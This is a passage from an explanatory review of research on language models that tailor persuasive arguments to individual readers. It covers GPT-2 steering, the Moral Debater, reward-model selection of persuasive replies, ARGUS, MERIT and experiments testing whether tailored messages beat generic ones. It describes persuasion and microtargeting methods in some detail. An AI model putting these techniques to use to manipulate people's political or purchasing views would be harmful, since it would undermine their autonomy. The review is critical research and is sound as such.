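As in CANDELA's planner, W is a table of learned weights and σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose there were only two issues, and one row of W contained the weights 2 and −1. A user with U = (1, 0) would get σ(2) ≈ 0.88 from that row, and a user with U = (1, 1) would get σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The decoder receives V along with the topic. Its training data pairs each claim with its writer's stances, so it can learn to word a claim differently for different values of V.

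The other method used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, further trained on about 400,000 arguments. The researchers represented a user's beliefs as a bag of words, a list in which order doesn't matter. For each big issue, they collected arguments for and against, and for each side they kept up to 25 words that were much more common in its arguments than in a random set. A user's bag combines the lists for all the stances the user holds.

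GPT-2 predicts each word from H, an internal record of the text so far. An algorithm called Plug and Play steers it by calculating a small change to that record, ΔH, that makes the words in the user's bag more likely. GPT-2 then predicts the next word from H + ΔH. The algorithm limits the change so that the text stays fluent. Only the bag of words differs between users, so GPT-2 doesn't need retraining for each one.

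Alshomary and colleagues illustrate this with the topic "whaling" and a user who is pro on "environmental protection" and "global warming" and con on "torture":

1. The system merges the word lists for these three stances into one bag.
2. GPT-2 reads the prompt and would continue with the word "sport".
3. The algorithm adjusts the internal record to favour words in the bag.
4. GPT-2 predicts again, and now the next word is "cruel".

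Without steering, GPT-2 wrote that whaling is a sport because it involves physical exertion and skill. When steered for a supporter of environmental protection, it wrote about "great harm to the environment" and said that the animals' lives are cut short "by being eaten alive".

To test whether the generated claims reflected the users' beliefs, the researchers trained a simple classifier for each big issue to guess the user's stance from the text. On average, the classifiers were right 54% of the time for the steered version of GPT-2 and 50% for the unsteered version. For the encoder-decoder network, adding the stances raised their accuracy only from 50% to 51%.

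That is a weak signal, but the test was very hard. Most topics have little to do with most big issues, and a claim about whether aliens exist rarely indicates a person's view of abortion. The classifier was right just 52% of the time even when it used claims the debaters had written themselves.

A test with human readers avoided this problem by using only topics with some connection to the issue. Three people read each of 90 claims and guessed the user's stance or answered that they were undecided. The majority guessed correctly for 44% of the claims from unsteered GPT-2 but only 37% of those from the steered version, largely because of the word lists. About a third of the words on the con lists were irrelevant, and about a third of the words on both the pro and con lists could appear in arguments for either stance. For a user who opposed abortion, for example, the system wrote that abortion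 is a personal choice and should be legal. After the researchers removed the unsuitable words by hand, the readers guessed correctly for 45% of the steered claims and wrongly for 26%, compared with 44% and 34% for unsteered GPT-2.

Even with better word lists, this system would not have been suited to persuasion. It learned to write what people with certain beliefs tend to say, and users couldn't choose which side it took. Given the grandfather's views, it might well have produced a claim against closing the high street, because other people with his views would write one. Tailoring requires keeping the stance fixed and choosing reasons that suit the reader. The researchers also didn't test whether the claims changed anyone's mind.

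### The Moral Debater

A user gives the Moral Debater a topic, a side and a set of moral foundations, such as care and fairness, and it writes an argument for that side that draws on those morals. Alshomary and colleagues built it by extending IBM's Project Debater, which finds relevant sentences in newspapers and puts them together into speeches. They added a moral filter between those two steps.

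The filter needs a classifier that recognises morals in a sentence. Only 220 arguments had suitable hand-made labels, enough for testing but not for training, so the researchers created labels automatically. They took the Reddit sentences that Schiller and colleagues had already marked with aspects, and used a lexicon to link the aspects to moral foundations. In a discussion of school uniforms, for instance, an aspect like "obedience" is linked to authority. This gave them about 230,000 labelled texts, but the labels were rough. When two of the researchers checked 100 of them, they both accepted only 44.

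On the 220 hand-labelled arguments, the classifier found an average of 57% of the cases of each moral, but only about 35% of the labels it assigned were correct. It still did better overall than one trained on Twitter posts.

The system first retrieves thousands of sentences on the topic. If the user has asked for care and fairness, it keeps only sentences in which the classifier finds one or both of those morals and no others. The sentences must also be likely to contain a claim or evidence. Project Debater's software then assembles the remaining sentences into an argument as usual. The care and fairness case against globalisation was that it harms indigenous peoples and cannot end gender inequality. The case built on loyalty, authority and purity was that it weakens nation-states and draws people away from old traditions.

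The researchers tested the system on ten topics, with arguments for and against each. They produced three versions of every argument: one based on care and fairness, one based on loyalty, authority and purity, and one with no moral filter. Only six people, three strongly liberal and three strongly conservative, ranked the versions from 1 (most effective) to 3. The table shows the mean ranks, so lower is better.

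| | Liberals | Conservatives | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | 1.80 | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| No moral filter | 2.03 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | 2.17 | 2.23 | 2.20 |

The conservatives ranked the version based on care and fairness first, by an even wider margin than the liberals did, and the version based on loyalty, authority and purity last. They should have preferred the loyalty version if arguments work best when they match the reader's values, as Feinberg and Willer's experiment on same-sex marriage had suggested.

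The filter may not have made the versions different enough for the test. Two of the researchers read all 60 arguments and marked the morals in them. Loyalty, authority and purity made up 66% of the morals in the version meant to focus on them, and 68% in the version with no filter. Only the care and fairness version had a clearly different mix, so the conservatives were choosing between one set of arguments about care and fairness and two sets that mostly appealed to authority.

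Moral foundations theory also holds that conservatives weigh all five foundations fairly evenly, so it doesn't predict that they will be indifferent to care and fairness. The two researchers rated the care and fairness arguments as better argued, giving them an average of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the ones about loyalty, authority and purity. Readers of any politics might prefer the care and fairness arguments for that reason.

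A study with six participants is too small to confirm or rule out any of these explanations, and the researchers called the results preliminary. The participants ranked how effective the arguments seemed and didn't report any change in their own opinions.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants what had influenced their rankings. In three-quarters of the answers, they valued the knowledge in an argument over the views it expressed, and in three-quarters they preferred information that was new to them. The Moral Debater could not select for either, because it chose sentences by their moral content and had no record of what a reader already knew.

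## How do current language models adapt an argument to a reader?

A current language model can tailor an argument to a reader from a short description, such as "owns a bakery and fears losing customers". Unlike the Moral Debater, it needs no purpose-built classifier. Developers can also train the model further, or add a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies by how much each is likely to change the reader's mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used all of these methods in experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, most of whom talked about politics with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them.

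### Prompts, fine-tuning and reward models

Participants first rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in their own words. In the simplest form of tailoring, the researchers added the rating and explanation to the chatbot's prompt, the text a model is given before it replies. For the baker, the prompt might include her rating of 20 out of 100 for the Saturday closure and her explanation that she would lose her best trading day, followed by an instruction to persuade her. This changes the words the model is likely to produce, but not its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The method therefore relies on what the model already learned about answering a worried shopkeeper.

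Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on chosen examples. Hackenburg and colleagues picked 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from their first study and trained models to imitate them. In the training mix they used to test tailoring, about half of the conversations came with a reader profile, which contained the person's initial rating and reasons, age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and how important they found the issue. A model could learn from these examples that, say, successful replies to people who know a lot about politics skip the basics. But a conversation with a profile attached may have succeeded for reasons unrelated to the profile.

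The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. Again, about half came with profiles. At each turn, the chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the last study), the reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the winner:

reply sent = the candidate yᵢ with the highest r(yᵢ, h, p)

Here h is the conversation so far, p is the profile and r is the predicted change. Suppose the chatbot has three candidates for the closure, and the reward model predicts these changes in agreement (the scores are made up):

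| Candidate reply | Baker | Grandfather |
|---|---|---|
| Vans can still deliver before nine | 6 | 1 |
| The market stood here before the traffic | 2 | 7 |
| The air would be cleaner | 3 | 3 |

With profiles, the baker gets the reply about vans and the grandfather gets the one about the market, for an average change of 6.5 points. Without profiles, if the reward model had learned only the averages (3.5, 4.5 and 3), both readers would get the reply about the market, for an average change of 4.5. In practice the difference should be smaller, because the conversation often contains the same information as the profile. Once the baker has mentioned her deliveries, for example, they are part of h, which the reward model uses as input.

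A reward model can also choose only among the candidates the chatbot writes. If all twelve are about clean air, the profile makes little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that their reward model helped the most advanced chatbots less because those chatbots wrote more similar candidates. They randomised whether the reward model saw the profile, to separate the effect of the profile from the effect of choosing among candidates. Tailoring added less than one point with every method.

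### Where profiles come from

A developer can ask people about themselves. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot over five days. They first completed a survey on their demographics, psychology, life events and hobbies, which typically took 26 minutes. For one group, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the answers into a written persona. For example, "need for cognition", a psychological scale, became "likes mental challenges", and a score of 4 out of 5 became "often stays on task". The persona then went into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the conversation starts.

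For another group, the chatbot began with no information. After each day, software summarised all the person's chats so far and added the summary to the next day's system prompt. A survey covers the same topics for everyone, including some that never become relevant, whereas this summary grows over time but contains only what came up in the chats. The software also has to select what to keep before the next topic is known.

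*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by writing a new profile for every topic. One component searches a person's past posts for material relevant to the opinion under discussion, and another condenses the results into a short profile. A model then uses the profile to predict whether a message would change the person's view. The most useful characteristics varied with the post and with the model making the prediction. The baker's worries about trade, for example, matter for an argument about the high street, but perhaps not for one about school uniforms.

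A system can also infer a profile from hints. If the baker mentions getting up at three to light the ovens, a chatbot can guess her occupation. It might also guess her income, politics or views on cars, but on much less evidence.

### ARGUS and the typical opponent

Hu's ARGUS, from August 2026, infers its audience from the topic alone. A user gives it a proposition and a side to argue, and a language model follows a separate instruction at each of several stages. In one of Hu's examples, the task is to support the proposition "Autonomous cars have safety algorithms".

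ARGUS first analyses the proposition, searching the web for background if necessary. It then assumes the audience takes the opposite side and builds an audience model, which lists the positions these people probably hold, the reason behind each, their emotional triggers and their values. In this case, the imagined sceptics think that "safety algorithm" is a marketing phrase, that software cannot match human judgment in unfamiliar situations, and that companies' safety claims lack independent testing.

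The audience model also suggests ways to connect the argument to the audience's values. In another of Hu's examples, the argument opposes the proposition "Hate speech is free speech". ARGUS lists a commitment to free expression among the audience's values and suggests presenting the argument as a defence of free speech, on the grounds that hate speech can silence minorities.

Next, ARGUS plans the text and gives each subtopic a rhetorical role. The roles are logic, emotion, credibility and evidence. The plan for the autonomous cars was:

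| Role | Subtopic |
|---|---|
| Logic | Define "safety algorithms" concretely |
| Evidence | Describe real systems and independent tests |
| Logic | Admit how the systems fail and explain what limits the harm |
| Credibility | Discuss transparency, oversight and accountability |

For every subtopic, the plan also lists the claims to make, the evidence to use and the rebuttal to expect. ARGUS runs a separate web search for each subtopic that needs evidence, whereas older systems usually searched once for the whole topic. ARGUS then scores its own plan and revises it if the score is too low.

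The finished argument first defines a safety algorithm as software that detects danger and reduces harm, then gives examples such as automatic emergency braking, described as "not marketing phrases". This order follows from the audience model, because a sceptic who thinks the term is empty might dismiss the examples if they came first. After the first draft, a language model scores the text for qualities such as persuasiveness and accuracy, and ARGUS rewrites the weakest aspects for up to two rounds. If a rewrite lowers the score, ARGUS keeps the earlier version.

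This method tailors the argument to a typical opponent, which is much coarser than tailoring it to a person. If asked to defend the Saturday closure, ARGUS would probably model an opponent worried about parking and trade. The resulting argument might suit the baker, but the grandfather would get the same one. ARGUS comes closer to tailoring for an individual when its input is a ChangeMyView post. Even then, as Hu acknowledges, the audience model is only a language model's plausible guess.

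The evaluation of ARGUS relied mostly on AI. GPT-5.4 compared ARGUS with four simpler methods that used the same language model, and ARGUS won between 58% and 89% of its comparisons, depending on the dataset and the writing model. GPT-5.4 also played a sceptic and rated how far each argument had changed its position, from 1 to 10. With GPT-5-mini as the writer, arguments from ARGUS averaged 7.75, while those produced by a single instruction to write persuasively averaged 7.35. ARGUS lost more comparisons when its audience model was removed, but removing the plan hurt its results more.

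Three students also ranked the arguments for 30 propositions, judging only how persuasive each one seemed, and ARGUS had the best average rank. The students' agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

### MERIT and the memory of what worked

ARGUS starts over with each proposition, whereas *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a seller who talks to the same customer year after year. Its customers are 60 invented people renewing their car insurance between 2015 and 2025. Each has a customer type (such as "skeptical" or "budget-conscious"), a dominant personality trait and an income bracket. Events such as an accident or a job loss change how they negotiate. Language models wrote most of the 643 conversations, including customers' lines, though people wrote some of those lines and checked the results.

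MERIT keeps four kinds of memory about each customer:

- a summary of every conversation and whether the customer accepted the offer
- estimates of the customer's state of mind, such as trust and price sensitivity
- a weight for each persuasion strategy, such as logic, emotion or credibility
- a record of the haggling, including the discounts requested and offered

It updates trust and price sensitivity after every turn, using a running average so that one remark doesn't change the picture too much:

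new estimate = γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × latest signal

If the current trust estimate is 0.6, γ is 0.9 and an angry message gives a signal of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.54 + 0.01 = 0.55. A strategy's weight rises when the customer seems close to a decision after the seller uses it.

MERIT also builds a library of lessons for each customer. For every turn in the first 80% of the customer's conversations, it writes three possible replies. GPT-5 picks the most persuasive and explains why it should work, and MERIT stores the reply and explanation as a lesson. In later conversations, it retrieves the eight most relevant lessons and adds them to the prompt along with the memories, so the language model doesn't have to be retrained. Such a system could note that the baker became more receptive when it mentioned delivery times but ignored what it said about the market's history, and use that the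 next time the council had a proposal.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on changes of opinion that real people had reported, whereas MERIT's record of what worked comes from language models judging conversations with invented customers. If those judgments are wrong, MERIT will store the wrong lessons and reuse them.

An AI judge rated MERIT's replies 4.10 out of 5 for persuasive appeal when it used a small language model, compared with 3.79 for the best alternative. With a larger model, the lead shrank to 4.74 against 4.68. Three human annotators judged that MERIT made more progress towards a sale than a rival memory system in 44 of 75 comparisons and less in 20. When Kirti and colleagues removed any one kind of memory, or the library, the score fell to between 2.2 and 2.6. The same small model with no added memory scored 3.2, so MERIT with one part missing apparently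 did worse than the model alone. This is strange if each part simply adds useful information, and it raises doubts about what the scores measure.

### Can a model predict what will convince someone?

All these systems rely on a language model's ability to work out from a profile which argument will suit the reader. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested this ability in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024), using data from debate.org, whose users recorded which side they agreed with before and after reading a debate. They gave four language models a user's traits and a debate about abortion, gay marriage or capital punishment, and asked them to predict whether the user would end up for, against or undecided. GPT-4 was right 44% of the time, compared with 40% for crowdworkers given the same task and 33% for random guessing.

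So GPT-4 did about as well as a human stranger, but neither did well. In predicting the stances voters held before the debate, the language models scored between 41% and 43%, while a conventional classifier trained on other voters scored 58%. The voters' traits evidently contained information that the language models didn't use well. Predicting final stances is also an imperfect test of persuasion, because a model can get many of them right by guessing what voters thought to begin with.

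The problem persists in more recent models. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on 3,016 pairs of replies to ChangeMyView posts. In each pair, only one reply had received a delta, which a poster awards to a reply that changes their view. Given each post and reply, the models played the poster and judged whether the reply had changed the poster's view. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of these errors may come from the data, since a poster may never have read the reply that received no delta. But the models' judgments matched one another considerably more closely than they matched the posters', which suggests that the models make similar mistakes about what persuades people.

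In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) controlled what each participant read. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, the participants read three Reddit comments, gave their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then simulated every participant, using a persona with that person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and initial view.

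The models' rankings of the comments barely correlated with those of the people they were simulating, with an average correlation between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match. People often disagreed about which comment was best, but each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever persona it was playing. This is a serious weakness for tailoring, which depends on recognising that an argument can convince one reader but not another.

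The models did better at predicting people's final views, but mainly because they were given the initial ones. In tests with three of the models, removing demographics and personality from the persona made no consistent difference. When the models had to infer the initial views from the rest of the persona, all six predicted poorly. Demographics and personality were also weak predictors of how the participants themselves changed their minds. A chatbot would probably learn more by asking the baker what she thinks of the closure than by studying her age and personality. This fits the results of the older chatbots that argued about meat and tuition fees.

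### Narrow groups and stereotypes

Tailoring by demographics also requires a model to predict accurately what particular groups think. This is hardest to check for people who belong to several groups at once, because surveys include few of them. A single round of a major US survey, for instance, contains only about thirty Black Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, combined 15 rounds of Pew Research Center surveys and compared such groups' answers with those simulated by eight models.

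Let s be the difference between a group's answers and those of the whole population. For real people who belong to groups A and B, the differences roughly add up:

s(A and B) ≈ s(A) + s(B)

Suppose half the population supports a policy, and support is 20 points higher in group A and 10 points lower in group B. About 60% of people who belong to both groups should then support it. A model that used only one label would predict 70% (from group A) or 40% (from group B).

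The models mostly behaved as if they had ignored one of the two labels. In 75% to 81% of cases, the error in a model's answer for a combined group was more like its error for one of the groups alone than like the sum of the two errors. In simulations with GPT-4o-mini's data, this figure was about 40% by chance for a model that combined both labels perfectly, and 84% for one that always ignored a label. GPT-5.5, at 79%, was no better than the older models. Telling a model to consider both labels, or to reason step by step, didn't help.

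The models were also little better than chance at keeping the label that mattered more. They were especially likely to drop race and religion, which had the strongest relationship with real opinions. An argument meant for Black Republicans might therefore be tailored to Republicans in general.

When models do use a label, they can rely on it too much. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of people who had answered large surveys in the United States and 62 other countries or territories, and had the models predict those people's answers. None beat the strongest of several simple statistical methods, which included a table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics. In the US survey, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the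 models' answers. A campaign that used the models to choose which group to target would have picked the wrong one at least half the time, and the larger models were no better.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that replacing a person's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2% of the answers' error. The studies used different models and measures, which may explain much of the conflict. The conflict may also arise partly because the effect varies by demographic trait. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that GPT-4o-mini exaggerated the influence of party and gender but not that of race or religion, and *Readable, Faithful, Used* found the weakest effects for race. A model's guess about an individual is unreliable whether the model overuses a label or ignores it.

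These tests measure how well a model predicts answers. A model that does this badly could still write a good argument for someone who has explained their concerns. The tests are a better guide to cases where the profile contains only demographics and the model has to infer the rest.

### AI judges and simulated readers

If models can't predict what persuades people, their judgments of tailored arguments are of little use. Researchers use AI judges because it is faster and cheaper than recruiting people who disagree with a proposition. But the judges' errors are systematic, so averaging thousands of judgments doesn't remove them.

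Chen, Chen and Li identified some of these errors. Posters were more likely to change their minds after replies that introduced new vocabulary, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. All eight models were also harder to persuade when told to predict the poster's reaction as observers instead of playing the poster.

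ARGUS shows how such a bias could affect the design of a system. On ChangeMyView posts, its arguments received lower persuasion scores when the plan relied more on emotion and higher ones when it relied more on credibility. An AI judge with the biases that Chen, Chen and Li found would produce this pattern even if emotion did not put these readers off, so a developer might wrongly conclude that it does. Hu's student annotators also seemed to value different qualities from the AI judges. They described some well-organised arguments as "correct but rigid" and responded to analogies and vivid storytelling, whereas the AI judges put more emphasis on structure and evidence.

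Simulated readers can also be far too easy to persuade. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had five advanced language models argue with simulated readers. They added a sixth persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. The repeating persuader came second of the six when an ordinary language model played the reader, and first when the reader's prompt also described how its beliefs were connected. In one case, repetition moved a simulated reader's belief about internet censorship from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments barely moved it.

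Moore and colleagues then built a different simulated reader that stores its beliefs as linked probabilities and updates them by fixed rules after each message. Against this reader, the repeated sentence came last, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less persuasive than against the other two. So the choice of simulated reader can determine which persuader looks best.

The new simulated reader is probably more realistic, but the evidence is limited. An AI judge rated its conversations about as human-like as those of real participants, but that rating relies on the same kind of judgment that is in question. When it was compared directly, on a single proposition, with people who had started from similar beliefs, its average error was 0.143, hardly better than the ordinary simulated reader's 0.145.

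## Do tailored messages persuade more than generic ones?

Experiments on people avoid the problems of simulated readers. In the simplest kind, each participant reads one message and then rates it or reports an opinion. Participants usually prefer a message that suits them to one written for somebody else. It is much less clear that a tailored message beats a good generic one, and an experiment with 8,587 people found no overall gain from tailoring.

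Most of these experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. The results show what tailoring achieved in 2023 and 2024, but they are only a rough guide to what it can do now.

### Messages matched to personality

The best-known evidence for tailoring by AI comes from four studies that the psychologist Sandra Matz and her colleagues published in 2024. The studies had seven parts and 1,788 participants, counting twice anyone who came back for the last part. GPT-3 or ChatGPT wrote the messages from very short prompts, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants judged the messages and filled in questionnaires about their personality or moral values.

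In the first part, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone adverts written for opposite ends of a personality trait. The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the advert for extraverts. People also tended to prefer adverts that matched their openness to experience and conscientiousness, but not their agreeableness. The pattern was the same in a second part with 471 people, even among those who knew that an AI had written the adverts for different personalities.

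Later parts of the research covered other products and topics, with less consistent results. People who cared more about fairness, loyalty or authority preferred arguments for climate action that appealed to those values, but the researchers found no such effect for care or purity. Matching messages about exercise to whether people focus on achieving good outcomes or avoiding bad ones had no significant effect.

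Almost all of these comparisons were between messages that suited the reader and messages that suited someone else, so they can't show how much more persuasive tailored messages are than generic ones. Only the last part included generic messages. ChatGPT wrote adverts for each of 297 people based on their most extreme trait, as measured by an earlier questionnaire. People who first saw a tailored advert for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a generic one. They also said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike sneakers, the differences were 0.17 points and about $5, and neither was statistically significant.

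The outcomes were participants' ratings of the messages and the amounts they said they would pay for a product or donate to a politician, not actual behaviour. Matching messages to participants affected these amounts less reliably than it affected the ratings. In a preregistered part, 320 people each saw one iPhone advert and one climate speech. They gave higher ratings to messages that matched their personality or politics, but matching had no significant effect on the stated amounts. Across all seven parts, 30 of the 33 effects were in the expected direction and 20 were significant.

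Matching had a smaller effect on political adverts. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, ran four studies in the UK, all based on openness to experience, which is roughly how much a person prefers the new to the familiar. In the first two, 440 and 804 people rated ten real political adverts from Facebook. A language model had already estimated how strongly each advert's text would appeal to open people. The researchers then calculated how badly each advert fitted each person:

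mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(advert's openness)|

Here z means that a score is measured in standard deviations from the average. If a person is one standard deviation above average and an advert is one below, the mismatch is 2. Ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell by 0.07 or 0.08 for each unit of mismatch.

For the other two studies, GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote adverts in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. About 800 people rated each model's adverts. With ChatGPT, ratings fell by 0.03 points for each unit of mismatch between advert and reader, so a perfectly matched advert would score only 0.06 points higher than one mismatched by 2 units. With GPT-3, the fall was 0.01 points and narrowly missed statistical significance.

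Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter when an advert reaches many people. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match persuaded another 2,490 of every 100,000 people. But they counted people as "persuaded" if their rating of the advert rose above the midpoint of the scale, which is far less than changing their vote. The studies also had no generic advert, so some of the difference may come from poorly matched adverts persuading less than a generic one would.

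In three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) again found that people rated matched adverts as more persuasive (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). Adding a pop-up warning about microtargeting to some of the matched adverts made no meaningful difference. The studies included only people with high or low openness, so the effect of matching would probably be smaller in the general population.

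Results for one trait may not hold for another. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone adverts for people high in openness or high in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. Each of 400 participants rated one of these adverts or a human-written equivalent. People high in openness who read the AI's openness advert rated their intention to buy the phone at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for other people who read it. The neuroticism advert seemed to do worse with its intended audience (3.77 against 4.15), though that difference was not significant. Both comparisons are between different people who read the same advert, so the first result could also mean that open people are keener on new phones.

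### Choosing from messages that people wrote

Political campaigns often have to decide which of their finished adverts to show to whom. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested how much campaigns gain by choosing well. The researchers first measured how different people responded to a set of messages, and used machine learning to predict which message would work best for whom. In a new experiment, they compared targeting messages this way with other strategies, including showing everyone the single message that had done best in the first stage.

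That single best message is a demanding standard because it had already outperformed the other messages. On immigration, targeted messages were still more than twice as persuasive, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. But the benefit of targeting differed substantially between the two policies tested, and it was smaller in a second experiment simulating a different kind of campaign.

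Targeting by one attribute helped, but targeting by several, such as ideology, age and moral values, worked no better than targeting by one. David Rand, one of the researchers, was referring to targeting by several attributes when he told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works". If the same were true of the Saturday closure, a campaign would need to know only whether the baker owned a shop.

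Tappin and colleagues knew how real people had responded to each message, whereas a language model writing for a new reader has to predict the response.

### GPT-4 and four political issues

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 make that guess in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Their 8,587 American participants first gave their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. Most then read a message of about 200 words in favour of a position on one of four issues, and answered five questions about how far they supported that position.

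The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. In the tailored group, GPT-4 wrote each message using one, three, five, seven or nine of the reader's attributes. The researchers instructed it to suit its arguments, tone and style to the reader without revealing that it knew anything about them. In the generic group, GPT-4 had the same role of "political persuasion expert" but no information about the reader. A third group read messages tailored to the wrong attributes, and a control group read nothing. The table shows the persuasive effect of each kind of message, in percentage points.

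| Issue | Generic | Tailored | Tailored to the wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| All four issues | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

The overall tailoring gain was therefore 4.83 − 6.20 = −1.37 points. This was not statistically different from zero (p = 0.226), but the 95% confidence interval implied by the p-value is roughly −3.6 to +0.8, so a large benefit from this kind of tailoring is unlikely. On China and NATO, the tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than the generic ones. Renewable energy is a poor test of any message because most people already supported it.

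On NATO, GPT-4's messages were nearly five points more persuasive when based on readers' correct attributes than when based on incorrect ones. Messages it wrote without any information about the readers were more persuasive than either.

More information about the reader didn't help much either. Each extra attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, and no single attribute was clearly more useful than the others. Readers noticed the fit only slightly. Those who read tailored messages were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say the message would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to them, and 3 points more likely to think an AI had written it.

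The experiment tested one model with one set of instructions. Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into it. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed and said they expected later experiments to find some advantage from tailoring.

### Generic, tailored and interactive messages

A generic argument can't respond to the reader's objections, so tailoring might work better in combination with a conversation, or conversation might work better than tailoring. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared the two in a pair of preregistered experiments in May 2024. One involved 1,862 Americans and was about immigration. The other involved 1,819 and was about how schools should handle controversial social and political topics. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing position, using one of four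 approaches:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's demographic and political characteristics
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it offered no arguments and asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change

Argyle and colleagues expected each approach to work better than the one before it. They based the interview on the theory that people resist arguments from outside and might be more open to their own reasons. They also intended the conversations to make people think harder about the issue, and so to persuade them by the central route of the elaboration likelihood model.

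The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation had similar effects, so the approaches didn't follow that order. Where an approach worked, it moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the control groups. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect on attitudes. The effects were similar in size for participants' stated willingness to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for.

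Argyle and colleagues estimate that their experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more between approaches, so they could easily have missed a one-point gain from tailoring. A gain that small would still be modest compared with the effect of the generic message, which required no conversation or information about the reader.

The researchers also compared GPT-4's messages under each approach. The generic and tailored messages differed in wording and style, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments largely overlapped. Argyle and colleagues wanted this overlap so that no approach would benefit from better arguments. But it also means that the experiments mostly tested whether it helps to present the same case differently. They show less about cases like the baker and the grandfather, who need different reasons to support the closure.

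People whose views moved towards their opponents' did not necessarily come to respect those opponents more. They became significantly more willing to see the other side as reasonable only after the two kinds of conversation about schools. This may be because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance of different views in those conversations, so respect for opponents was part of the message.

### Tailored appeals for donations

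With charitable appeals, researchers can measure what people do with money as well as what they say. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed American participants six short posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. People and GPT-4.5 each wrote generic posts and posts for 24 types of reader, defined by age group, gender, politics and religiosity. Every participant saw a generic, a tailored and a falsely tailored post from each kind of author. Falsely tailored posts were written for someone very different from the participant. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post for young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

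Participants had a ten-cent bonus, which they could keep or divide among the charities. In the first study, with 658 people, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, while falsely tailored posts raised less. In the second study, with 642 people, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones. The gain from tailoring was significant this time, but it was only about a quarter of a cent per post.

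In the first study, the human writers were students and researchers trained in behavioural science, who wrote for all 24 types of reader. In the second, they were members of the public who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. Caffier and colleagues suggest that the second group understood their readers better, which made tailoring more effective. This can't explain any improvement for GPT-4.5, because both studies used the same AI posts. The increase in donations from tailoring also did not differ significantly between human and AI authors, so the reason for the change remains unclear.

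Ratings of the AI's posts followed a different pattern from donations. In the second study, participants gave GPT-4.5's generic posts an average of 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its tailored posts 4.93, and its falsely tailored posts, which relied on wrong information about the reader, 4.55. By this measure, accurate tailoring didn't make the posts more persuasive, and false tailoring made them less so. Falsely tailored AI posts also received the lowest ratings in the first study.

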